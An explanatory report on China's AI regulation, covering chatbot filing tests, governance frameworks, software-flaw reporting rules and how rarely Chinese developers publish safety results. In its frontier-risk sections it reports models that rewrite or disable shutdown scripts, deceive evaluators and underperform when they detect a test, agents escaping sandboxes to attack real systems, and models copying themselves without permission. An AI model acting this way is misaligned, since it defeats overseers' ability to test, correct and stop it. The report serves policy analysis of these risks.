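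Scholars have disagreed about whether the process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who thought that many companies merely had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that regulators had turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's description fits public chatbots better. The 2022 rules let a company register up to ten working days after launch, but a company now has to wait for approval before launching a chatbot. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that does not pass can adjust its model and try again. A start-up could still run out of money before it passes, which would have much the same effect as failing.

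The wait is usually two to five months. That range comes from ChinaTalk's reporting, and neither Article 17 nor the standard sets it.

### A student start-up files

To find out what a small company faces, a ChinaTalk reporter posed as a start-up of Peking University students who had fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model. The reporter messaged sellers on the shopping site Taobao who offer help with AI assessments. The sellers quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan, roughly $2,000 to $11,000.

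Because the students changed Qwen's weights, they would need the full filing. One seller offered to write the documents in fifteen working days, expected the review to take about four months, and promised a full refund if the CAC rejected the application. Other sellers offered to keep revising the documents. The students would still have to fix the model themselves. In the smallest refusal tests the standard allows, with 300 questions from each bank, their model would have to refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. Starting again after a rejection could stretch the process to a year, and by then a newer model might have made the product obsolete.

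Alibaba's earlier filing of Qwen would help somewhat. ChinaTalk argues that companies building on approved open models have less to do. But the company remains responsible for its own service. On 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's police ministry warned that a filing for the underlying model does not automatically exempt the companies that use it, according to National Business Daily's *Generative AI Safety Needs All of Us* (2026).

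The students might make a profit on the filing. ChinaTalk's registry analysis found that dozens of cities offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. Xuhui District in Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. A team that paid the highest consultant's fee and received the lowest of these rewards would still make 420,000 yuan.

Companies could not count on the money, though. Many schemes pay only companies registered locally or only for a first filing, some require a minimum model size, and others award the money competitively. The rewards also make the number of filings a poor measure of progress in AI, let alone in safety, because some companies may file partly for the money and local governments like to cite the totals.

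### Who sees the results

The CAC receives the self-assessment and the test questions, and can use the model before launch. The public gets a list of approved services. ChinaTalk's two registry datasets, updated to November 2025, together have more than 6,000 entries, which show who filed what, where and roughly when. The government does not publish the assessments or the names of services stuck in review.

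The list isn't much use for assessing a particular model. ChinaTalk found that it generally records model families rather than versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single entry from when DeepSeek first filed, so an outsider cannot tell from the list whether the company tested R1 at all.

The standard requires companies to carry out a new in-house assessment after every important update, and says that an assessor should be able to inspect the records. If developers comply, they should have unpublished, model-specific safety results for each major release of a public chatbot in China, at least for content.

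The standard requires providers to tell users about the service's limitations and give them summary information about the model and algorithms, but it does not require providers to publish any test scores.

Even the full assessments might not reliably show what companies do. In 2026 police across China inspected AI services that had completed a filing or registration. The police ministry's bureau reported that the most common kind of sham compliance was buying security equipment without using it and announcing rules without following them. It described filing as "an entry procedure, not proof of safety". The bureau named no companies and gave no numbers, and the police have an institutional reason to point out gaps in a procedure run by the CAC. Still, it is unusual for one part of the Chinese state to say so plainly that another's approval doesn't prove a service is safe.

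*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, similarly says it is unclear how far companies will follow the standards while they are rushing to release models. CSET's analysts also complain that the authorities often publish the full text of new standards months late.

### What the tests leave out

None of the 31 risks is about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An assessor could classify instructions for growing a pathogen as "endangering national security" or as harm to another person's health, but the standard does not require any questions about pathogens. It requires at least fifty questions on the risk that covers national security and the national image, and these could all be about maps and the flag.

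Regulators could add questions about weapons without a new law, as Ng pointed out, but that would still leave loss of control untested. The filing tests check whether a model gives acceptable answers to questions, but a model could refuse all 500 forbidden questions and still disable software meant to shut it down. A test for loss of control has to examine what a model does over many steps, with tools and some freedom to act.

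For security, the standard requires companies to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and vulnerabilities in the code they build on. They must also monitor for malicious inputs and prepare emergency measures. These are sensible requirements for any online service, but a company could meet all of them without learning whether its model can help someone attack a power station.

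In the New York Times report, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasted China's rules with California's AI law, which requires companies to plan for the possibility that a system escapes human control or causes many deaths. China's rules, he said, put more weight on information control and data protection. When the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security came out in 2025, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, similarly judged that they still focused on current harms, as the drafts had.

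### Frontier risk enters official documents

Chinese officials were writing about frontier risk well before 2026, mostly in non-binding documents. TC260 covered frontier risks in its first AI Safety Governance Framework, as *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2024. The framework is a general account of AI risks and possible responses, and TC260 has updated it every September since.

Framework 2.0 followed in 2025. It dealt with catastrophic risks, as the Carnegie Endowment discusses, and introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the grade depends on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The last criterion matters for frontier risk because it gives regulators a reason to treat a more capable model more strictly, even if it does the same job as a less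 capable one. The framework was not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs come from bodies that include the national cyber-emergency centre, a police research institute and CAICT. *AI Safety in China* reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting. The priorities TC260 published a few days later included more ordinary concerns, such as agents, guardrails, data protection and services that imitate people, but not biological weapons or loss of control. The group can draft standards but cannot require companies to run tests.

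TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents, which is not binding either. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but some of its proposed measures, such as limits on autonomy, suggest concern about maintaining human control.

The CAC then addressed frontier risk directly at a press conference on 1 September 2026, where Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its cybersecurity bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk. According to Guangming Online's *AI Currently Faces Five Main Safety Challenges* (2026), Wang said that an "extreme loss-of-control risk" had appeared and cited recent incidents in which AI agents under evaluation had escaped their sandboxes and attacked real systems outside them. Wang also said that AI was lowering the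 barrier to entry in biology and genetics.

Concordia AI's headline that the regulator had flagged risks where AI meets biology was fair, but Wang described the danger as research that breaches ethical limits and did not mention weapons. Wang's fifth risk was foreign "technological hegemony", under which Wang accused some countries of concocting false test reports to smear other countries' models. These were remarks to the press and created no obligations.

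TC260 released Framework 3.0 two weeks later. The CAC guided the work, and research institutes and companies took part, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses loss of control in detail, while the filing standard does not mention it. The framework describes models that rewrite or disable shutdown scripts, deceive evaluators, and deliberately perform worse when they detect a test. It warns that such behaviour could undermine safety testing. The preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

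Framework 3.0 also discusses the trade-offs of open models. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. Closed models' safeguards, however, are hard for outsiders to check. Its concerns about cyberattacks cover both criminals using AI and agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. But the document also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, so it is not a plan to slow development.

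Companies have no legal duty to follow Framework 3.0, but regulators can measure companies against it when supervising them, Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview carried by Huaqiao's *News 1+1* (2026). Because officials can summon managers and withhold approval, the framework may still have some force. It is too early to know, and no regulator is known to have delayed a model because it did badly against the framework on loss of control.

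These ideas would more reliably gain force through the filing tests. TC260 published a technical document on generative AI safety in February 2024, a draft national standard in May 2024 and the final standard in April 2025, which took effect that November. At the same pace, a standard based on Framework 3.0 would apply from about May 2028. It could happen faster, because companies were already using TC260's technical guidelines for their filings in 2024, before there was a national standard. If TC260 issued a similar document with questions on biological weapons, developers would probably start answering them within months.

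China has so far issued no binding rules for models that might evade shutdown. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but *AI Safety in China* concluded that it created no new obligations for developers. Geopolitechs' commentary on Framework 2.0, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, observed that the CAC had been in no hurry to write more binding law on AI and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Chinese regulators have since issued binding rules on AI companions, which ban AI partners for minors, so they can evidently still act when a risk worries them enough.

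### Whether compliance displaces deeper safety work

The simplest version of the displacement argument is that compliance takes resources away from safety research. Before its stock-market listing, Z.ai warned investors that complying with half a dozen or more sets of AI rules was a substantial burden. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such documents, but this burden could certainly affect a small firm. Five students who spend three months on blocked terms can't spend that time studying deception in language models, though they probably wouldn't have studied it anyway.

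The cost argument is weak for the leading developers. The highest fee ChinaTalk was quoted, 80,000 yuan, is about 0.004% of what Z.ai spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. Large companies do much more of the work themselves, so their true costs are higher, but ChinaTalk doubts the requirements are a major inconvenience for companies with large budgets. Frontier labs also don't seem to wait two to five months for each new model, since few developers have refiled for updates.

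A stronger argument is that the filing tests may draw companies' attention away from other risks. After their 2026 inspections, the police reported that most operators still concentrated their protective resources on reducing wrong statements in model output, as one would expect if companies prepare for the test they face. But the inspections covered all kinds of filed and registered services, most of which don't come from frontier developers. The finding also can't show what companies would have done without the filing rules. They might have studied loss of control, or they might have spent the money on making their chatbots faster.

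The counterargument is that filing has forced companies to build things that frontier safety also needs. A developer that complies has staff who write hostile questions, software that classifies the answers, and a routine for testing each major update. Officials can also demand access to a model before launch, which governments elsewhere have often had to negotiate. On this view, a developer could adapt its tests from banned political content to banned chemistry content by hiring some chemists and changing the questions.

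The rules have also created a market for AI testing. Western testing companies mostly depend on customers who choose to pay for safety, whereas China's filing requirement gives every company that offers an AI service to the public a reason to buy. RealAI sells help with filings, adversarial testing and monitoring after launch, and its services also cover loss-of-control scenarios. It publishes research on AI safety as well. BotSmart offers tests of "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to judge the output of other models. The internet companies NetEase, Baidu and ByteDance have expanded their older cybersecurity products into AI testing. RealAI and NetEase also helped draft the national standard, so they know its requirements well.

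At least one example suggests that this market can support frontier safety work. Z.ai has said publicly that it uses NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment, according to ChinaTalk. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI, though it isn't clear what work the agreement covers.

These tests would work better for some AI risks than others. Question banks are fairly good for checking whether a model refuses to help with biological or chemical misuse, but less good for showing how much it could help an expert who gets around the refusals. Lists of blocked terms are nearly useless for loss of control, because testers need to build environments in which an agent can act and then look for behaviour that nobody listed in advance. ChinaTalk suggests that liability could create demand for this kind of testing, because if regulators punished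 companies for what their agents do, the companies would need evidence that a keyword test cannot provide.

The size of the market is very uncertain. BotSmart has claimed that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028, growing at 22.3% a year. Those two totals imply growth of about 28% a year, and because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", they could include a great deal of ordinary cybersecurity and content moderation. ChinaTalk thought the figures were inflated.

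The March 2026 article also found that Chinese regulators had barely reacted when leading models did badly on tests of frontier risk. It appeared before the CAC's warning about loss of control and before Framework 3.0, so companies may now have more reason to buy deeper tests. RealAI is well placed to know whether they are buying them, but it declined to tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has.

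## How China handles reports of software flaws and AI incidents

A company that tests its own model may discover a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a hospital's network. Little public evidence shows what Chinese AI developers do with such findings, but much more shows how Chinese companies handle software flaws, the mistakes in code that let an attacker in. Chinese researchers find many of these flaws, intelligence services want them, and since 2021 the state has regulated who is told about them. China's handling of software flaws is therefore the closest available guide to how officials might treat dangerous findings about AI.

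### The 2021 rules

The industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry jointly issued the rules in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. They mainly require a company that learns of a flaw in its own product to report it to the industry ministry within two days. Most fixes take longer than that, so the ministry will often know about a flaw while attackers can still use it.

For a flaw that is not yet public, Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a law firm's commentary, list these main rules:

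| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| The product's maker tells the ministry | Compulsory within two days |
| Anyone else tells the ministry | Encouraged |
| A researcher tells the product's maker, in China or abroad | Encouraged |
| A researcher tells any other foreign organisation or person | Banned |
| A researcher publishes before the maker has acted to fix the flaw | Banned, though the ministries may publish early themselves |
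| A researcher publishes tools made for attacks | Banned |

Researchers also must not deliberately exaggerate how dangerous a flaw is. A maker that refuses to correct a breach of the rules faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for a company like Alibaba. If researchers or the firms that employ them break the rules, the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence.

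Some of this is normal practice. Google's researchers usually give a company ninety days to fix a flaw before they publish it. American agencies also keep some of the flaws they find for their own hacking, after an internal review. But China requires companies to report flaws to the government, which private companies in the United States do voluntarily.

The rules are vague about who counts as a maker and how serious a flaw has to be. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that the vagueness may be deliberate, because it lets officials enforce the rules when it suits them.

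### The Log4j case

The best-known test came within three months and involved Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. Developers had built it into thousands of products. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, privately reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports the program. The flaw let attackers easily take control of a machine.

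Apache was still preparing a fix when someone else made the Log4j flaw public. A third party told the industry ministry about it on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Alibaba reported it to the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache. The Chinese government gave the 13 December date to an American inquiry, CBS News reported.

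On 22 December a Chinese newspaper revealed that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its threat-intelligence platform, according to the South China Morning Post. Alibaba Cloud said the next day that its engineer had followed industry norms and that it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was. It promised to improve its compliance.

It is hard to find a rule that Alibaba broke. Shen notes in *Apache Log4j bug* that companies must report flaws in their own software, but the rules only encourage them to report flaws in other people's. Log4j was Apache's, and companies are allowed to tell a foreign maker about a flaw in its software. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely relied on a clause in Alibaba Cloud's contract with the platform. The ministry never published its reasons. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's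 *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reports that Beijing sent a statement about the flaw but did not answer the board's question about a sanction.

The board worried that the rules might give Beijing early access to serious flaws, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. The board found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before it became public, CyberScoop reported. The suspension was also a mild punishment. Still, an engineer at a Chinese AI lab could reasonably conclude that their employer might be punished even if they follow professional norms and the text of the rules.

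### Whether Chinese researchers went quiet

If the rules frightened researchers, foreign companies should have received fewer reports from China. Scott and colleagues counted how often Microsoft, Apple, VMware, F5 and Red Hat credited Chinese organisations with finding flaws in their products. The number at Microsoft fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, then stayed about 61% below what a statistical model predicted from the earlier trend and from reports by everyone else. Scott and colleagues found no clear effect of the rules at Apple, VMware or Red Hat, and F5 had credited no Chinese organisations to begin with.

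Scott and colleagues included July 2020, more than a year before the rules took effect, because a draft law had just revealed that reporting would become compulsory. But they note that the United States was imposing sanctions on Chinese firms at around the same time. *Sleight of hand*, a later Atlantic Council study by Cary and Del Rosso (2023), attributes the drop to the sanctions.

Microsoft credited fewer flaw reports to Chinese organisations, but the number credited to individuals, to organisations of unknown nationality or to no one rose by about as much. Researchers may have kept reporting flaws but stopped naming their employers. Counting only the named Chinese organisations would have made it look as if much of the work had stopped, and counts of published AI safety research could mislead in the same way.

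### Where the reports go

China has several databases of software flaws. An office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, runs one called the CNNVD. In November 2017 the American security firm Recorded Future tested whether the ministry was delaying publication there. The firm measured how long the CNNVD and its American counterpart took to list each of 17,940 flaws that had become public over two years.

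The Chinese database, the CNNVD, was usually faster than the American one, listing flaws after an average of 13 days against 33. Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* found 268 exceptions, which the American database had listed within six days and the CNNVD only after more than 28. Of these, 43% were highly severe, compared with about a third of all flaws. The CNNVD took 57 days to list one flaw in Microsoft Office, and a suspected Chinese hacking group was using it in the meantime. The paper concluded that the Ministry of State Security probably checked serious flaws for their usefulness in spying before publishing them.

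The analysts also examined 32 flaws that Chinese hacking groups' malware had exploited. The American database listed 31 of them first, although it was normally first only about half the time. Two other findings weaken this evidence. The American database was also first for 11 of 13 flaws linked to American government hackers, perhaps because it gives priority to serious flaws. And the CNNVD listed 30 of the 32 within six days, which is a short delay.

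The strongest evidence came in February 2018, when the analysts checked again and found that someone had backdated 267 of the 268 exceptions by an average of 57 days, which erased the delays. They found no altered dates in a sample of other flaws. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* treats this as tacit confirmation of the original finding. The changes show that the CNNVD wanted to hide the delays, but embarrassed officials might also have hidden delays caused by incompetence.

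The French security firm Intrinsec later reported a similar case in *China* (2024). A critical flaw in Fortinet's software became public on 9 February 2024, and the CNNVD listed it about thirteen days later with a false, earlier date. The false date is more suspicious than the delay, because thirteen days was also the database's average delay in 2017.

All the flaws in these comparisons were already public somewhere. The two-day reports matter more because they concern flaws that may still be secret. They go to a different database, which belongs to the industry ministry, though Intrinsec mistakenly says they go to the CNNVD. Cary and Del Rosso used regulations, membership lists and procurement documents to trace where the reports go next.

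The ministry must pass the reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT, the national cyber-emergency centre. CNCERT runs its own database and shares the contents with partners, including the Beijing branch of the state-security office that runs the CNNVD, a known military contractor, and a university centre that researches both attack and defence. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared this to making American companies report flaws to the government's cyber-defence agency and then inviting the CIA and the NSA to become partners in its database.

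This is a route the reports could take. Cary and Del Rosso do not follow any particular flaw from a compulsory report to an attack, and they could not see much of the ministry's database, which is open only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number. They also calculate from minimum membership quotas that 151 companies must report at least 1,955 flaws a year to the CNNVD, 141 of them critical. The number the companies actually report may differ.

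Other evidence supports the same conclusion but does not prove it. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and it considered the compulsory reporting rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. In leaked chats attributed to i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor, employees discussed a request to the police ministry for unknown flaws from a domestic hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The chats are more direct evidence that flaws reach the state and its contractors, but those flaws came from a contest, not from compulsory reports.

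*China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, a later study by Recorded Future, goes a little too far in concluding that the rules give the state "first access" to unknown flaws. The maker knows before the ministry does, and a foreign maker may know too.

The ministry could also use the reports for defense by sharing them with security companies, which could then learn to detect an attack before a fix exists. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge this benefit but could not confirm that the companies get the reports. One foreign firm told them it was handing over information about flaws in its own software and getting nothing back, while reports from Chinese researchers had fallen sharply.

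### Reporting AI incidents

The system for software flaws already covers some AI products. In February 2026, the industry ministry used its database to warn users about the AI agent OpenClaw, and researchers from CAICT and two universities published a flaw in the agent along with a patch. These were ordinary software security problems in a product that contains a language model.

Since November 2025, national cybersecurity rules have also required companies that operate networks, including AI companies, to report serious incidents, in most cases within four hours. An AI developer would have to report a major data leak or a crippling attack on its chatbot. The rules probably wouldn't apply if a model tried to copy itself during a laboratory test and did no damage.

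TC260 published a guide to AI emergencies in September 2025. It covers incidents involving harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. Companies grade each incident from 1 (most serious) to 4, based on the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. They should have response teams and automatic alerts, run drills, and be ready to suspend a service or retrain a model. AI Safety in China reports that companies must also notify regulators of significant incidents.

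The guide briefly mentions models that share hacking techniques but does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Its example of a top-level incident is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Companies could adapt these procedures to frontier risk, as they could the filing tests.

Reports of software flaws and AI incidents both go to officials, and the public sees few of them. Outsiders mostly learn about problems at Chinese developers when independent testers find them or a company discloses them, as MiniMax did with M4.

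Some of the institutions that handle software flaws also work on AI safety. CAICT, for example, is one of four bodies that oversee the industry ministry's flaw platform. AI Safety in China lists an official from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, the state-security office that runs the CNNVD, among the vice-chairs of TC260's AI safety working group. A developer that reports a dangerous capability to the authorities therefore can't assume that only safety specialists will read about it. The centre's presence doesn't prove that AI findings will reach intelligence officers, however, since it may be there for its relevant expertise.

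### Which AI findings the precedent covers

The precedent best fits tests of hacking ability, because they can turn up real software flaws. If M4 found ten unknown flaws in an American browser, MiniMax could tell the browser's maker, and the rules would encourage it to tell the ministry too. After the Log4j case, leaving the ministry out would be risky. MiniMax could not send the list to the British AI Security Institute or a foreign university until the flaws were public. If the flaws were in MiniMax's own software, it would have two days to report them.

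Like the export draft, the flaw rules should not stop the company from publishing M4's score on a standard hacking test. But they give a company some reason to search less thoroughly for flaws, because the reporting deadline applies only to flaws it has found. The company could also make the model worse at hacking, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack data from training.

A prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen is only partly comparable to a software flaw. Publishing either one before a fix could help criminals, and officials might well want to hear about the prompt first. But the 2021 rules concern the security of network products, and it is unclear whether they cover such a prompt. An intelligence service also has much less use for it than for a flaw that gives access to a foreign ministry's email.

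So far, at least some Chinese work on biological risk is public. Researchers at Peking University and two other Chinese universities worked with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton to test AI models that design proteins. According to AI Safety in China, they published results showing that attacks on the models' safeguards succeeded up to 70% of the time. A company might be more cautious than these academics about publishing flaws in its own product.

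The flaw rules assume that a maker can repair its product, after which researchers may publish. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a rule that made researchers wait for a fix might keep them silent indefinitely.

The comparison with software flaws is weaker still for loss of control. Officials may want to know that a model evades shutdown, and the developer may find it embarrassing, but that knowledge doesn't help anyone break into a computer. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a study in which more than half of 21 models showed a tendency to copy themselves without permission.

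The precedent has almost no bearing on research into training methods or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A better way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests has little value to a spy, and it protects more people if other developers copy it. Alibaba and two Chinese universities have co-authored a public paper on finding the parts of a language model that relate to safety. The rules on software flaws give Chinese companies no reason to keep such work to themselves, though the companies may have commercial reasons to do so.

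## How often Chinese developers publish safety results

A SemiAnalysis review published in October 2026 counted how often the nine leading Chinese developers release safety results, covering 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review, relaying a Reuters report, gives the main totals. *Cheaper, Meaner and No Snivelling* (2026), from the Russian cybersecurity news site SecurityLab, adds details about timing.

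| | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Model-specific safety result published | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Nine of the 31 releases had results at launch and 16 had them later, which leaves six unaccounted for, perhaps because SemiAnalysis could not date their results. Another 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813. They presumably came with some statement about safety but no test result for that particular model.

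SemiAnalysis is a company that sells research on chips and AI, not a safety organisation, and it takes a strong interest in American controls on China. In December, for example, its newsletter published *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which described restricted Nvidia chips reaching China and declared that an "Intelligence War" had begun. SemiAnalysis also used its October count to argue that Chinese safety rules affect services already in operation more than the pace at which companies build and release frontier models. This interest and this argument are reasons to look closely at what SemiAnalysis chose to count, but not to distrust the totals, since anyone can look up the same releases.

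### What counted as a result

A safety result counted if it was public and concerned a specific version of a model. It could cover harmful answers, attempts to get around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General safety policies did not count. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December, which came too late for the count and would not have qualified anyway.

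This definition excludes models whose developers describe their testing in detail but give no scores. It includes models tested only for privacy leaks, so the 3.6% overstates how often companies publish anything on frontier risk. According to SecurityLab, only four of the nine disclosures at launch described behavioural safety, meaning how the model acts. Only three documents included tests of abilities relevant to cyberattacks or biological risks.

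Z.ai's GLM-5.3 received the closest thing to a proper assessment of such abilities. Z.ai trained the model to find software vulnerabilities and limited access to selected security partners. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

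A score like that is useful to anyone worried about cyberattacks, but it is also good advertising. Companies that sell to programmers and security firms have a commercial reason to publicise their model's skill at finding software flaws, but not its skill at advising people on growing pathogens. Published results on dangerous capabilities may therefore lean towards hacking, whatever the companies test in private.

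Of all 857 releases, 96.4% have no model-specific safety result. SecurityLab calls reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the most noticeable gap because 93% of those releases have no published results. If the two figures use the same definition, though, reasoning models are slightly more likely than other models to have published results.

For the 16 safety results published after a model's launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. A late result can still help a company decide whether to keep using a model, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the weights, unless the developer ran the test before launch and was slow to write it up.

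### Flagships and variants

Chinese developers often release a large model together with smaller versions, versions for coding or images, and compressed copies that run on cheaper machines. The count gives each of these the same weight as the large model, which can produce odd results.

Suppose company A releases two flagship models and 18 small variants, and publishes thorough safety results for both flagships. Company B releases two flagships and no variants, and publishes results for one of them.

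| Invented company | Results published | Share of all releases | Share of flagships |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| B | 1 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

Company B looks five times as open as company A when measured by the share of all releases with published safety results, but it published half as many results and none for one of its best models.

The same could be true of the real figures. Suppose that 90 of the 857 releases were flagships, or ten per company, and that every published result belonged to one of them. Then 34% of flagships would have a result, compared with 3.6% of all releases. But only 10% of flagships would have had one at launch, because only nine results were published at launch. Counting only flagships could therefore greatly raise the share of releases with a result, but the share with one at launch would stay low on any reasonable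 guess about the number of flagships.

Leaving out all the variants would also be a mistake, because further training can weaken a model's refusals, and a version trained for coding may be better at hacking than the original. A fair count would probably include flagships and any variant whose abilities or safeguards differ much from those of a model the company has already tested. A compressed copy for mobile phones usually wouldn't need its own safety report.

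The published totals combine all nine companies, so they don't show which ones disclose more. A developer with many models can dominate the totals, and Alibaba is the most likely to do so because its Qwen family comes in so many sizes and versions. The totals also combine almost six years. Few developers anywhere published safety tests with their models in 2021 and 2022, so a low average over the whole period could hide a recent improvement.

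### The Western baseline

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so there is no American or European figure to compare with the 3.6%. The share for American flagships would be much higher, since OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish a long safety report, called a system card, with each major model. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card. Google and Meta have also released many small open-weight models, which would lower their share in a count of all releases.

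Two indexes from December 2025 compare Chinese and Western companies by the same method. The first, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, has 100 yes-or-no indicators that cover the whole life of a model, from its training data to how people use it, so safety testing is only one part. The researchers use public documents and any information companies submit.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company strictly, quoting what it has disclosed on each indicator and explaining the score. The first 15 points all concern training data, and DeepSeek earned four of them. It got credit for explaining where its synthetic data came from and what it was for, and for describing how and why it filters data. It got none for describing its sources as web pages and e-books, because it did not make clear whether it had collected them itself or used existing collections. It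 also lost a point for not naming its web crawler. Someone had asked on GitHub for the name and received no reply.

These are reasonable things to want to know, but they have little to do with frontier risk. A company could gain several points by naming its data suppliers and still publish nothing about whether its model evades shutdown.

The second index comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of independent experts grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. It relies on public evidence and a voluntary survey, so a company that does good work in private and ignores the survey will get a poor grade.

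| Company | Country | Stanford score out of 100 | Future of Life Institute grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 46 | C+ |
| Google | United States | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | United States | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | D |
| Meta | United States | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | D− |
| Mistral | France | 18 | Not graded |
| xAI | United States | 14 | D |
| Z.ai | China | Not scored | D |

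The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are in the middle of this group on Stanford's measure. DeepSeek scored just above Meta, and both Chinese companies scored higher than Mistral, the only European company in the table. IBM, which does not build frontier models, scored 95, so a company can get a high score if it chooses to.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked three American companies substantially ahead of the next tier, which consisted of xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Companies in that tier still had major gaps in risk assessment disclosure, safety frameworks and governance, though some had recently taken promising steps. Even Anthropic, which ranked first, drew criticism for leaving out a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task.

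Meta and xAI got the same grade as DeepSeek and Z.ai without a Party cell or a filing with the CAC, so a company can also disclose very little under an elected government. This suggests that Chinese state control is not the main cause of weak disclosure, since one would then expect the Chinese companies' grades to stand apart from the rest. The Chinese companies may still have different reasons for their low grades, and eight companies are too few to separate the effect of the political system from that of money, company culture or a preference for open weights.

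Both indexes are now a year old, and the rules have changed since. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. China requires companies to give their test results to officials. American disclosure may therefore improve relative to Chinese disclosure even if companies run the same tests.

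Researchers can also compare companies without relying on what they disclose. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up when a user tries common tricks. A company's score does not depend on how much it publishes. But refusals are only one part of safety, and the index does not show what the developer knew before launching a model.

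### What the companies promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed a set of AI safety commitments through an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. They promised, among other things, to have teams responsible for safety, to test their models for weaknesses and to be more open about their safety practices and their models' limitations.

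The promise about openness is loose enough that a signatory could keep it by publishing a general description of how it manages risk. Signatories did not promise to publish scores for every model. Most of the 813 releases without a disclosure are therefore not clear breaches, and those from before December 2024 can't be breaches. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties.

Zhipu had already made a more specific promise. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which severe risks they would test for and at what point a risk would become intolerable. They also agreed to tell the public how they were carrying out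 these commitments.

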